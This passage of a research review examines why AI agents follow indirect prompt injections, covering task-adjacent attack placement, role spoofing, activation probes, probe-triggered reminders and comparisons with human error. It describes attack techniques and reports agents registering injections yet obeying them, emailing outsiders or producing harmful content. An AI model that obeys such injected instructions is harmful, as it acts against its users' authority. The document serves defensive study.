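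An injection's position can matter more than any of these. In another experiment by Korgul and colleagues, the user asked an agent on a copy of LinkedIn to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. Attacks succeeded 4% of the time in a random post and 52% in the "About" section of the candidate's profile. When the user told the agent to check that section, the rate fell to 1% in a random post and rose to 59% in the "About" section. The difference between locations is partly an effect of fit, since the agent would expect to find the answer in the "About" section. This suggests that an injection can be more likely to succeed in a relevant place even if its content is not especially relevant.

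An agent may also finish before it reaches the injection. In Rashidi's scenarios, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 12 times out of 20 when the injection was in the first tool's output, 4 times when it was in the second and 2 times when it was in the third. Much of the decline came from runs in which the agent had already answered the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the attacks, but in 9 of the 20 runs with the injection in the first tool's output, it called no tools and so never read the injection.

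How important fit appears depends on the model. As newer models learn to reject crude attacks, the success rate of off-topic injections falls toward zero, and most attacks that still work are subtle. Fit can then look more important even as the overall danger declines. Luna followed 17.5% of Chang and colleagues' rewritten attacks and GPT-4o mini followed 45%, although neither followed any of the originals. These older results are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail, even if the direction of the effect is the same.

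### How far the claim stands

An agent that resists off-topic attacks may still follow task-adjacent ones. All four models that Chang and colleagues tested did worse on the rewritten cases, though three of them had resisted every original. A developer who tests an agent only with crude, unrelated demands is likely to overestimate its safety.

The stronger claim that fit itself makes the agent comply has less support. The best evidence comes from the light rewording by Korgul and colleagues, which covers two tasks, and the plan edits by Patlan and colleagues, which required access to the agent's memory. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. They make it plausible that fit has an effect, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

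A cleaner test would keep the injections the same and change the user's task. Suppose one injection asks the agent to send an outsider a copy of an invoice, and another asks it to invite an outsider to a meeting. A researcher could test both on an agent forwarding the invoice and on an agent rescheduling the meeting. Each injection would be on-topic for one agent and off-topic for the other, so differences in wording and apparent harm would cancel out. AgentDojo already pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same area, and Chang and colleagues have labeled the pairs by topic, so much of the material exists. The researcher would still have to put the injections in equally prominent places and count only the runs in which the agent read them.

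## What happens inside a model when an injection succeeds?

An agent might follow an injection because nothing in the model registers the attack, because the model mistakes the instruction for the user's, or because it registers the attack and goes ahead anyway. Researchers who examine models' internal activity have found that models often treat text that sounds like the user as if it came from the user, and that a model can register an injection and still act on it. But nearly all the attacks they used were overt, so the findings may not hold for injections that fit the user's task.

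### What a probe measures

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out what these numbers encode, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

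z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In an invented example with only two activations, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5 and the constant is −2. Then z = 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the score is about 0.82. Real probes do the same calculation with thousands of activations.

Suppose a probe scores three injected emails at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean emails at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each injected email with each clean one makes nine pairs, and the injected email scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. Like d′, AUROC measures sensitivity and doesn't depend on the criterion. If the scores followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, a d′ of 1.5 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86.

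A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of emails, but the model may not use that information, and the information may not concern the injection. For example, if the injected emails were all longer than the clean ones, a probe could score well by detecting length.

### Text that sounds like the user

Ye and colleagues designed their probes to avoid this kind of problem. In ordinary conversations, a user's message carries a user label and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations could learn to detect either the label or the style. They took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different labels in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and the model's reply. Since the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the label changed the activations. They call the probability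 it assigns to the user role "Userness".

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they relabeled users' messages as tool output, the messages' average Userness remained between 76% and 88% across the models, while the score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. The probes had learned only the effect of labels, but they responded mostly to how the text sounded. The researchers conclude that the models represent "labeled as user" and "sounds like a user" in nearly the same way, and that style has more influence than the label when the two conflict. They call this role confusion.

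To test whether role confusion affects behavior, researchers hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They used 212 templates to vary the text around the command but kept the command the same. Some templates claimed that the user had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers measured Userness on the command alone, before the agent had written anything.

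The templates that claimed to come from the user produced the highest Userness. Even among those templates, attacks with higher Userness succeeded more often, so the presence of that claim doesn't fully explain the link between Userness and success. The templates also differed in other ways that could have affected success directly, so the experiment doesn't prove that role confusion caused the agents to comply. In separate experiments, Ye and colleagues imitated models' own reasoning to get them to accept requests they would normally refuse.

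Their four models are of moderate size, but attacks that imitate a role have also worked on stronger ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) compares how often a model carries out a task when an injection requests it with how often it does so when a real user does. With AgentDojo's usual formatting of tool output, which makes roles harder to imitate, GPT-5.4 followed injections 86.6% as often as it followed users. Claude Opus 5 resisted injections with that formatting, but without it, it followed them about as often as it followed users.

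When the user's request makes clear whether a command should be carried out, models can represent this internally. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave two open models the same short command either as a request to execute or as a note to summarize, with or without quotation marks. Their probes distinguished the two uses with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks accompanied one use in training and the other in testing. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

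The two studies are compatible. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the user's own words made clear what to do with the command, whereas Ye and colleagues changed only the label. Models may therefore infer a command's status mainly from wording, and do so accurately when the user has been explicit. That would make a model vulnerable when the user's request is vague and the injection sounds like a continuation of it. However, the command in Ye and colleagues' agent experiment was unrelated to the task of summarizing a web page, so their result explains how an off-topic injection can succeed. Nobody seems to have measured whether task-adjacent injections have higher Userness.

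### Registering an injection and following it

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's activations reveal that it has just read an injection, whether or not it obeys. They ran eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. They recorded the activations each time an agent was about to respond, and labeled that moment "exposed" if the latest tool output contained an injection.

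Linear probes trained on office and Slack tasks reached AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on banking and travel tasks, with attack templates and agent instructions that were not in the training data. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test data, but the signal was strong across many neighboring layers. It was also present in two models before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945.

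Many of these agents still followed injections. Dong and colleagues call the difference a knowledge-action gap, meaning that the activations register an injection but the model acts on it anyway. To examine it, they took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it, all from banking and travel settings where attacks often succeeded. GPT-5.4 then read the agent's reasoning and next action and sorted the turns into three groups:

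- In 47.0%, the agent recognized a risk in its reasoning but did not defend against it.
- In 30.9%, the agent never discussed the risk.
- In 22.1%, the agent reasoned defensively and its action did nothing to advance the attack.

The 47.0% are the clearest evidence of a gap because the agent stated the problem explicitly. However, the label was broad and could apply if the agent merely mentioned that an instruction conflicted with the original task. It is less clear that the agent "knew" about the problem in the 30.9%, because a probe can extract a pattern that the rest of the model never uses. Not all of these turns are successful attacks, either, since an agent can ignore an injection without discussing it.

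To identify what the probes were picking up, Dong and colleagues also prompted each model to judge 128 statements about its situation and compared its answers with the probe's scores. The plain statement that there was a risk of prompt injection was not the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. For the three models that followed the fewest attacks, the best matches were about how injected instructions affected what the model was about to do. Dong and colleagues suggest that the signal is more useful when tied to the next action, though eight models are too few to establish this.

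### A reminder triggered by the probe

If models register injections without acting on the signal, a well-timed reminder might help. In the defense built by Dong and colleagues, a probe checks the agent's activations before each response. If the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the system starts the agent's reasoning with a short passage written as the agent's own thoughts. In it, the agent notes that it has read untrusted content and resolves to carry out no task from that content and to use only the facts it needs for the user's request. The reminder stays in force for the next three turns.

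The table shows attack success in difficult banking and travel settings, and utility on tasks without attacks. The last column gives attack success for a simpler defense that adds a safety reminder to every tool output.

| Model | Attack success | Utility | Attack success with simple reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 2.9% | 65.6% → 69.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% → 3.2% | 50.7% → 50.0% | 8.5% |
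| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% → 3.0% | 93.8% → 88.2% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% → 0.0% | 92.4% → 89.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% → 7.0% | 70.6% → 66.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% → 0.0% | 91.4% → 91.8% | 0.0% |

The large drops in attack success support the idea that these models can resist if something directs their reasoning to the problem. The utility figures come from 291 runs per model, so the apparent gain for Qwen3-8B could easily be due to chance. Starting every turn with the same passage reduced attack success about as much as using the probe did, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's utility to 54.3%, so the probe helps mainly by limiting how often the passage appears. For the two largest models, the simple reminder worked almost as well without a probe.

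Some attacks succeeded even with the passage in place. In one run, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The agent reasoned only about restaurants and chose one, then sent an email to an outside address as the injection instructed.

The passage also rules out legitimate embedded instructions. In another of Dong and colleagues' examples, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice about a rent increase. The agent correctly reasoned that it should not redirect a payment, but it also decided that the user only wanted it to read the notice. The good results in the table may therefore depend on how few of the test tasks require an agent to follow instructions in what it reads.

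### Presence and influence

Methods that read a model's internal activity don't all detect the same thing. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five of these methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. They calculated AUROC separately for attacks the model followed and attacks it resisted.

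PIShield and Attention Tracker show the contrast best. PIShield is a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, using activations at the last token of the prompt. Attention Tracker uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Attention operates through many components called heads, and Attention Tracker monitors heads whose attention tends to shift from the user's instruction to an injected one. Its score rises as these heads attend less to the user's instruction.

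| Method | What it looks for | Qwen: followed / resisted | Gemma: followed / resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention leaving the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | Exposure to an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Adapted role probe | Injected text treated as system text | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| J-lens | Concepts related to an attack | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
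| PIShield | Presence of an injection | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

PIShield did best on attacks that failed, and Attention Tracker did best on attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that some signals reflect the model's recognition of an attack, while others reflect the attack's influence on the response. A blatant injection is easy to recognize, so a probe for the presence of an attack responds strongly and the model is more likely to reject the injection. A subtler injection may leave a weaker trace while having more effect on what the model writes. If so, such a probe could score very well on a collection of mostly failed attacks but miss many of the attacks that succeed.

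The wording of the attacks could explain part of the split. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions account for 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could appear to track success there by responding to the added wording. They account for only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, yet the contrast between PIShield and Attention Tracker is just as clear there. Gupta and Tembey also had to adapt several of the methods to a single prompt format, and tested single responses instead of agents that take several steps.

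Training separate probes for presence and success gives a more direct test. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, did this with six open models on four simple tasks, such as translation and summarization. For each attention head, they computed the share of attention that goes to the developer's instruction:

ρ = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

A probe trained on these shares detected injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Qin and colleagues also used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, but the AUROC was only 0.707. A second probe, trained on attack outcomes, reached 0.953 on that task. The two probes relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, about 10 heads were enough to detect an injection, while predicting success typically took 100 to 300.

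Success is harder to predict for agents. When Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an attack on Qwen3-8B would eventually succeed, the probes had AUROCs between 0.825 and 0.891. An agent's later steps also affect the outcome, which may be why the model's state at a single moment predicts it less well.

### Changing the activations

All of this evidence is correlational. To test for causation, Yu and colleagues copied activations from one run of a model into another. They paired AgentDojo runs that had the same user task, where the agent followed the injection in one run and resisted it in the other. Copying layer 20 activations from the hijacked runs into the resisted runs raised attack success in the resisted runs to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random change. Copying in the other direction lowered attack success in the hijacked runs to 15.2%.

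The copied activations carry everything that differs between the runs, so copying them shows where the decision happens but doesn't explain it. In a simpler test, Yu and colleagues changed only the part of the activations that distinguishes instructions from data. This never changed which tool Qwen-2.5-7B chose when they did it at layers 8 to 16, but it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Probes could already detect the distinction at layers before these. The prompts asked for different tools and contained no attacks, so the test is only indirect evidence about injections.

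*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) also finds that compliance builds up gradually. Replacing a model's entire running state at layer 24 had an effect of 90.5% on the study's measure, compared with 21.4% for replacing the output of either main component of that layer. Most of what determined compliance had therefore formed in earlier layers. These results help explain a knowledge-action gap, since the model can encode a distinction at a point where it does not yet affect the model's behavior.

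### What else a probe can learn

Some of the high scores may not show that a probe can recognize malicious instructions. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious banners in screenshots shown to a web agent. It reached an AUROC of 0.998, but it could not reliably tell those banners from banners of the same size, font and color filled with gibberish. It may have learned mainly that a banner was present. When the injections were in text, the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given four numbers about each step, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000. In real use, there would be no clean version to compare against. The study covers one model and 20 test runs.

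*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found similar shortcuts in six open models. Kale and Vishwanath followed Dong and colleagues' method, which compares moments just after an injection with other moments in attacked runs. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. A classifier using only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

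A fairer test compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. The probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications they had been trained on, so they had learned something about injections, but less than the original score suggested. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 80% of the clean twins, 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack, and 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

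Dong and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that their probes rely less on shortcuts when trained on more data, citing a smaller gap between training and test scores. They also report an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks. But Kale and Vishwanath point out that new test data can't expose a shortcut present in both the training and test data. For example, AgentDojo's banking tasks share patterns of position and length with its office tasks, so testing on one after training on the other wouldn't reveal a probe's reliance on those patterns.

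Better training data prevents many of the false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training set as examples of what not to flag. With the same classifier, false alarms fell from 59% to 17% on clean twins, from 95% to 11% on look-alikes and from 81% to 33% on harmless instructions, which were not among the added examples. But in new applications, the improved probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the original. Lower scores overall explain part of this drop, since the improved probe ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the original did.

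A probe can also learn which dataset an example comes from. If all the attacks come from one dataset and all the harmless prompts from another, the probe can score well just by telling the datasets apart. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Max Fomin, who found that probes for malicious prompts did substantially worse on a dataset left out of training.

### The missing comparison

Most of the attacks in these studies are recognizable from their wording, so a probe can detect them without comparing them with what the user asked for. Dong and colleagues used six templates, including a bare to-do item, an order to disregard earlier instructions and a formatted message presented as coming from the user. Qin and colleagues mainly used standard attacks that override the developer's instruction, and many of Gupta and Tembey's examples are demands for secret information or an end to safety rules.

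That comparison matters more when an injection is task-adjacent because, as Chang and colleagues note, a classifier then has to separate on-topic injections from legitimate task content. A probe that responds to any directive in tool output would flag both fraudulent and genuine payment requests. Kale and Vishwanath's harmless instructions show how common such false alarms can be, though those instructions were for human readers and had no role in the agent's task.

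No published probe study appears to vary how closely an injection fits the user's task while keeping the rest of the attack the same. *AlignSentinel* (2026) comes close. It tests detectors on tool outputs written by GPT-4o, which contain malicious instructions related to the agent's function, legitimate instructions, or no instructions. But it doesn't compare these attacks with unrelated ones, and an instruction can relate to an agent's general function without fitting the user's current request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections close to the intended task, could supply material for a better test.

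Researchers could apply probes to the same injection under two user requests, one that the injection fits and one that it doesn't. If the exposure signal were weaker when the injection fit the request, the model would be failing to register the attack. If the Userness score were higher, that would point to role confusion. If the exposure signal were equally strong but the model complied more, that would point to a knowledge-action gap. Researchers could test all three explanations on the same activations, but existing studies have not established which one makes task-adjacent injections succeed.

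## Do agents and people fail for the same reason?

People and agents may both make mistakes by trusting text that fits its context, but there is little evidence that the same process causes both. The main difference is what they can check the text against. Someone who reads that Moses took the animals on the ark knows that it was Noah, but an agent that reads a plausible instruction often has no such fact to contradict it and has to judge whether the user would allow the action.

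The argument for a shared cause has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People miss a wrong word more often when it fits the surrounding meaning.
2. They miss it because they accept a statement once enough of it agrees with memory, without checking every part.
3. Agents follow a malicious instruction more often when it fits the user's task.
4. They follow it because they accept an instruction once enough of it agrees with the task, without checking whether the user authorized it.
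5. So partial matching explains both failures.

The claim about when people miss a wrong word is well established. Partial matching explains it well, but other explanations are possible.

Agents probably follow malicious instructions more often when the instructions fit the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* adds evidence from seven models. Its "near-target" attacks seek something close to a correct answer, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. With three attempts per case, they succeeded more often than unrelated attacks on every model. On document-based tasks, attacks that sought an error had a success rate of 19.2% on Claude Opus 5 and 33.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 2.4% and 0.4% for unrelated attacks. But the two kinds of attack have different goals, and a wrong starting time is a smaller request than most. The study notes that closeness alone does not determine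 success, and it did not test whether closeness helps an attacker whose goal is fixed.

The fourth premise, about why agents comply, has no direct support. It also assumes that the agent has something to match the instruction against.

### Facts and permissions

A reader can catch the Moses error by recalling Noah. An agent that was asked for a summary and finds a request for payment needs to know whether the user would allow the payment, and it can't learn that from the invoice however closely it reads. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, put this formally. An action *a* oversteps when the authority it uses is not contained in the authority *A* that the user granted:

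auth(a) ⊄ A

A command to delete an account does harm only if the deletion falls outside *A*. Li and Zhao argue that *A* is absent from the text a model reads, so training can teach the model only the surface signs of an attack. They cite a model that was trained to resist injections but carried out 78% of a set of attacks, such as one that presented the deletion of an account as software testing. The same model without that training refused.

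Li and Zhao go too far in saying that authority is absent from the text. A request for only a summary gives some indication of what the agent may do, and the role label shows that the request for payment came from a tool. This evidence is not conclusive, because users rarely list everything they permit.

Some injections do conflict with something the agent can see. In Chang and colleagues' example of the false invoice total, the agent can compare the false figure with the real one, much as a reader could if the Moses question came with the story of Noah printed above it. The near-target attacks that sought errors were largely of this kind, because the attacker could add text to the document but not remove any. The models that gave wrong answers usually had the right ones in their input, much like the people who studied the correct fact minutes earlier and still missed the distortion. However,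 unlike the Moses question, these injections openly tell the model what to answer, so a model that complies may have detected the conflict.

An injection that adds a step, such as paying an invoice, may not conflict with anything the agent knows. In that case, partial matching can't explain the failure, because the agent would find no mismatch even if it checked every word. A closer human counterpart is a clerk who pays a convincing invoice for goods nobody ordered, perhaps after reading it carefully.

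If agents followed malicious instructions only because nothing contradicted them, they should follow an instruction less often when the user's own words rule it out. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It gave 16 models tasks in nine simulated apps and planted different messages around the same task. In some, someone the user knows asks the agent to change a detail the user has specified, such as a new password. In others, a record the agent has to read asks for an action outside the task. When both kinds were present and the agent read them, it followed the acquaintance in 46.2% of runs and the off-task instruction in 19.5%.

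Agents therefore obeyed the request that contradicted the user more often than the one that only added something. The gap is wider for some of the strongest models. Across all runs with both messages planted, Claude Fable 5.1 followed the off-task instruction in 0.3% of runs and the acquaintance's request in 35.6%. Lia and Dipta also tried the method on ten AgentDojo tasks with three models. The models followed an acquaintance's request in 24 to 34 of 40 runs, and an injected instruction in 0 to 7.

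Some of these failures are debatable. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to refund a friend, and the friend's payment note asks for the money to go to a sister's account. Lia and Dipta count compliance as a failure, but many people would do as the friend asked. The agents were also told never to ask anyone for confirmation, so they couldn't resolve doubts by asking. The results show that agents give other people's wishes too much weight, but not that they overlook the conflict.

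### Rival accounts

The other explanations blame something besides incomplete matching. They predict different things about which attacks succeed.

| Account | What goes wrong | What should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Partial matching | The agent checks only part of the instruction against the task | Overlap with the task, even if the agent has the facts to object |
| Role confusion | The agent treats tool output as the user's words | Wording that sounds like the user, whatever the subject |
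| Noticing without acting | The agent registers the injection but the signal doesn't govern its action | How strongly the signal affects the action, since it should be present even when attacks succeed |
| Helpfulness against caution | The trained tendency to help outweighs the tendency to avoid harm | How useful the request looks and how visible the harm is |
| Social engineering | The agent believes a false pretext | A convincing reason or claim of authority |
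| Missing context | The agent lacks a person's sense of who is asking and what is normal | The sender and the setting, which should affect people more than agents |

Ye and colleagues tested attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning and found that absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). If agents weighed the reasons an attacker gives, the absurd ones should have worked badly. When another model rephrased the text to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Style therefore mattered far more than the quality of the argument, which favors role confusion over any account based on plausibility. But these attacks were requests for prohibited content in a user's message. Reasons may matter more in an email whose style doesn't suggest any particular speaker.

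OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering, and an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for the company but hears from customers, some of whom lie. On this view, recognizing an injection is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the agent often lacks the context it would need. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack written as a routine email about a company restructuring. It worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for research on emails about hiring. The email shared the user's subject and claimed that the agent had authorization, so either could explain why the attack worked.

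The comparison with people describes the agent's situation well but doesn't explain how the deception works. A lie might persuade a person through sympathy or fear and a model in some other way. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) rejects a shared cause, arguing that web agents have structural flaws rather than psychological weaknesses. That may be true of the mechanism, but a structural flaw could still produce the same pattern of mistakes that people make.

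Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that training gives models separate tendencies to be helpful, honest and harmless, but no reliable way to weigh them against each other. An attack succeeds by strengthening the wrong tendency. Millière rejects the objection that models fail to see that a request is absurd, because many effective attacks are not absurd and models can identify the absurd ones when asked. In some of Millière's tests, DeepSeek R1 raised a safety concern in its written reasoning and then produced the harmful content.

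People face such conflicts too, and con artists exploit them, especially when the victim is stressed or overworked. Millière thinks people resist better because they can stop and deliberate. But deliberation did little for people who missed the error in the Moses question. Both can be true if deliberation helps people resolve a conflict they have noticed but rarely helps them notice one. In that case, Millière is describing a different human weakness from the one behind semantic illusions.

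Millière's examples are mostly requests by users themselves. Obeying a planted instruction is different from helping the user, so the tendency to help benefits the attacker only if the agent already takes the instruction as part of the user's task. Millière's account can therefore explain why agents follow planted instructions only when combined with task fit or role confusion.

The evidence on whether visible harm deters agents is mixed. In *On Task, Off Track*, near-target attacks aimed at a harmful result succeeded less often than those aimed at an error (4.1% versus 19.2% for Claude Opus 5), as one would expect if visible harm made agents more cautious. But in Lia and Dipta's study, agents obeyed an acquaintance about as often when asked to move money or credentials (44.8%) as when asked to make a reversible change (45.9%).

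Dong and colleagues found signs of an injection in the activations of agents that followed it. Something similar happens without an attacker. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Qwen model separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The study describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. The two figures aren't comparable, because the detection rate depends on the criterion (how much evidence the model needs before it flags a hazard) and AUROC does not. A model with a strict criterion would show the same gap.

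*The Agent Knew* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish tool calls that carried out an injection from all other calls, including those an agent made after reading an injection and ignoring it. On attacker goals that were not in the training data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.995 for Gemma-4 and 0.93 for gpt-oss. However, it could be detecting only the agent's decision to comply, and not any recognition that complying is wrong. The attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, which claim to come from the user, so the result may not extend to subtler injections. The nearest human parallel is the lower confidence of people who miss a distortion.

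**Missing context.** According to Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, people weigh what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is appropriate in their role, while models reduce all of this to similarity between pieces of text. People also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop when something feels off. Lia and Dipta's results fit this description in one respect, since agents complied at similar rates with relatives (40%), friends (48%) and coworkers or managers (44%). People would presumably differ more in how they treat these groups, but the study didn't test people.

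The essay also says that models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a child, which is hard to reconcile with Claude Fable 5.1's 0.3%. People's sense of context can also fail badly. The essay describes a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. The managers misjudged who had authority over them, which is much closer to an agent's mistake than confusing Moses with Noah is.

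Several of these accounts could be true together. An instruction that fits the task may look useful and sound like the user, and a model might still detect that it didn't come from the user.

### Why trusting a good fit can be right

An agent that more readily follows instructions related to the user's task may be doing what is best on average, though all of these accounts treat its compliance as a defect. *RAISED* (2026), a proposal for training agents, points out that tool output can contain instructions the agent needs, such as a website's request to enter a code it has sent by email.

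Bayes' rule shows how far a good fit should raise an agent's trust. Let *L* mean that an instruction is legitimate, *M* that it is malicious, and *R* that it looks related to the task:

P(L | R) = P(R | L) P(L) / [P(R | L) P(L) + P(R | M) P(M)]

In an invented example, an agent encounters 1,000 instructions in tool output, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 malicious. Of the legitimate ones, 90% look related to the task. The rest look unrelated, like the request for a code from an inbox when the task is to book a hotel. Only 20% of the malicious ones look related. Then

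P(L | R) = (0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.995

For instructions that look unrelated, the same calculation gives about 0.86. Suppose that following a legitimate instruction gains the user 1 point and following a malicious one loses 50. Following the related instructions then gains 882 points and loses 200, while following the unrelated ones gains 98 and loses 800. The right policy here is to follow only the related instructions, even though this lets 4 attacks through.

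An attacker who knows about the policy can defeat it by making every attack look related. The agent now encounters 882 legitimate and 20 malicious instructions that look related. Each is still about 98% likely to be legitimate, but following them all gains 882 points and loses 1,000. The agent is no worse at judging instructions, but its estimate of how often related instructions are malicious is now wrong because the attacker had a reason to change that rate. Partial matching misleads people in much the same way when a psychologist deliberately picks the wrong word.

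People and agents could therefore both fail because they rely on a rule that usually works, even if the processes that carry out the rule have nothing in common.

Nobody has shown that agents follow a policy like this. If they did, they should become more cautious as the stakes rise, because the policy takes into account how much harm a mistake would do. But compliance rates were similar for payments and reversible changes, which is evidence against such a policy, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

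### More compliance without worse judgment

The Bayesian account also affects how to read an attack success rate. If an agent follows related instructions more often, it should follow more of the legitimate ones as well as more of the malicious ones. A rise in attack success could then come entirely from a change of criterion. In another invented example, an agent rejects these shares of the instructions it reads:

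| Instruction | Malicious, rejected | Legitimate, rejected | Attack success rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks unrelated to the task | 90% | 40% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Looks related to the task | 60% | 10% | 40% | 1.5 |

Attacks succeed four times as often when they look related to the user's task, but the agent is exactly as good at telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones. It only requires more evidence before it rejects an instruction that looks relevant. If a study reports only the attack success rate, readers can't distinguish this change from a real loss of sensitivity.

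The human experiments don't have this problem to the same degree. A question that names Moses and one that names a less similar figure have the same correct version, which names Noah. If people hear all three questions in the same session, the same false alarm rate applies to both wrong names. So if they catch fewer close substitutes than distant ones, their sensitivity is lower for the close ones. Nobody has shown this for agents, because studies of task-adjacent injections seldom include legitimate instructions that fit the task equally well.

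### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary four properties of the malicious instruction separately: whether it shares the task's subject, gives a reason, sounds like the user, and conflicts with a fact the agent has. This makes 16 versions. Each would need a legitimate counterpart, worded the same but authorized by the user's request, making 32 conditions.

For example, a supplier's email might ask for a copy of an invoice to be sent to an outside accountant. Different versions of the case vary whether the user is dealing with that invoice or rescheduling a meeting, whether the email gives a reason, whether its phrasing resembles the user's or the supplier's, and whether the user's address book lists a different accountant or none. In the legitimate version, the user has said that the supplier may decide who receives copies.

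Models and people would get the same inbox, the same request and the same option to ask the user. Afterwards, the researchers would ask each of them whether the user had allowed the action, as Erickson and Mattson checked whether people knew about Noah. The researchers could also apply probes to the open models. They would then need the control that Gupta and Tembey used, harmless text built from the same templates as the attacks, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a template.

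The accounts would then come apart:

- If partial matching is the cause, a shared subject should lower d′ in both groups when there is a conflicting fact to find, and do much less when there is none.
- If agents are using fit as a sensible guide, a shared subject should change the criterion and leave d′ alone.
- Role confusion would show up as a large effect of user-like wording in models, even on unrelated subjects. People who can see the sender's name should be less affected.
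- If pretexts do the work, the stated reason should matter most, and a weak reason should do worse than a good one.
- Models that comply and then correctly answer that the user had not allowed it would support noticing without acting, or a conflict between helpfulness and caution. Varying the harm could help separate those two.
- If agents lack people's sense of context, changing who sent the email should affect people much more than models. This would need a fifth property.

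Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Lia and Dipta come closest on one point, comparing two sources of unauthorized instructions on the same tasks, but they include no matching legitimate instructions and no human participants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails vary what the user has delegated, and Zhang and colleagues vary the stated reason while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Combining these designs to test models would be fairly easy. Testing people would take more work, because participants would have to handle a realistic inbox for long enough to stop expecting a trick in every message.

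## What does this mean for detecting injections?

A detector that reads only the tool output can't reliably recognize a task-adjacent injection. A supplier's email asking for a copy of an invoice to be sent to an outside accountant can be legitimate or an attack, depending on whether the user has let the supplier decide who receives copies. A detector that sees only the email must classify it the same way in both cases, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the attack. On a test made up of such pairs, its hit rate would equal its false alarm rate, for a d′ of 0.

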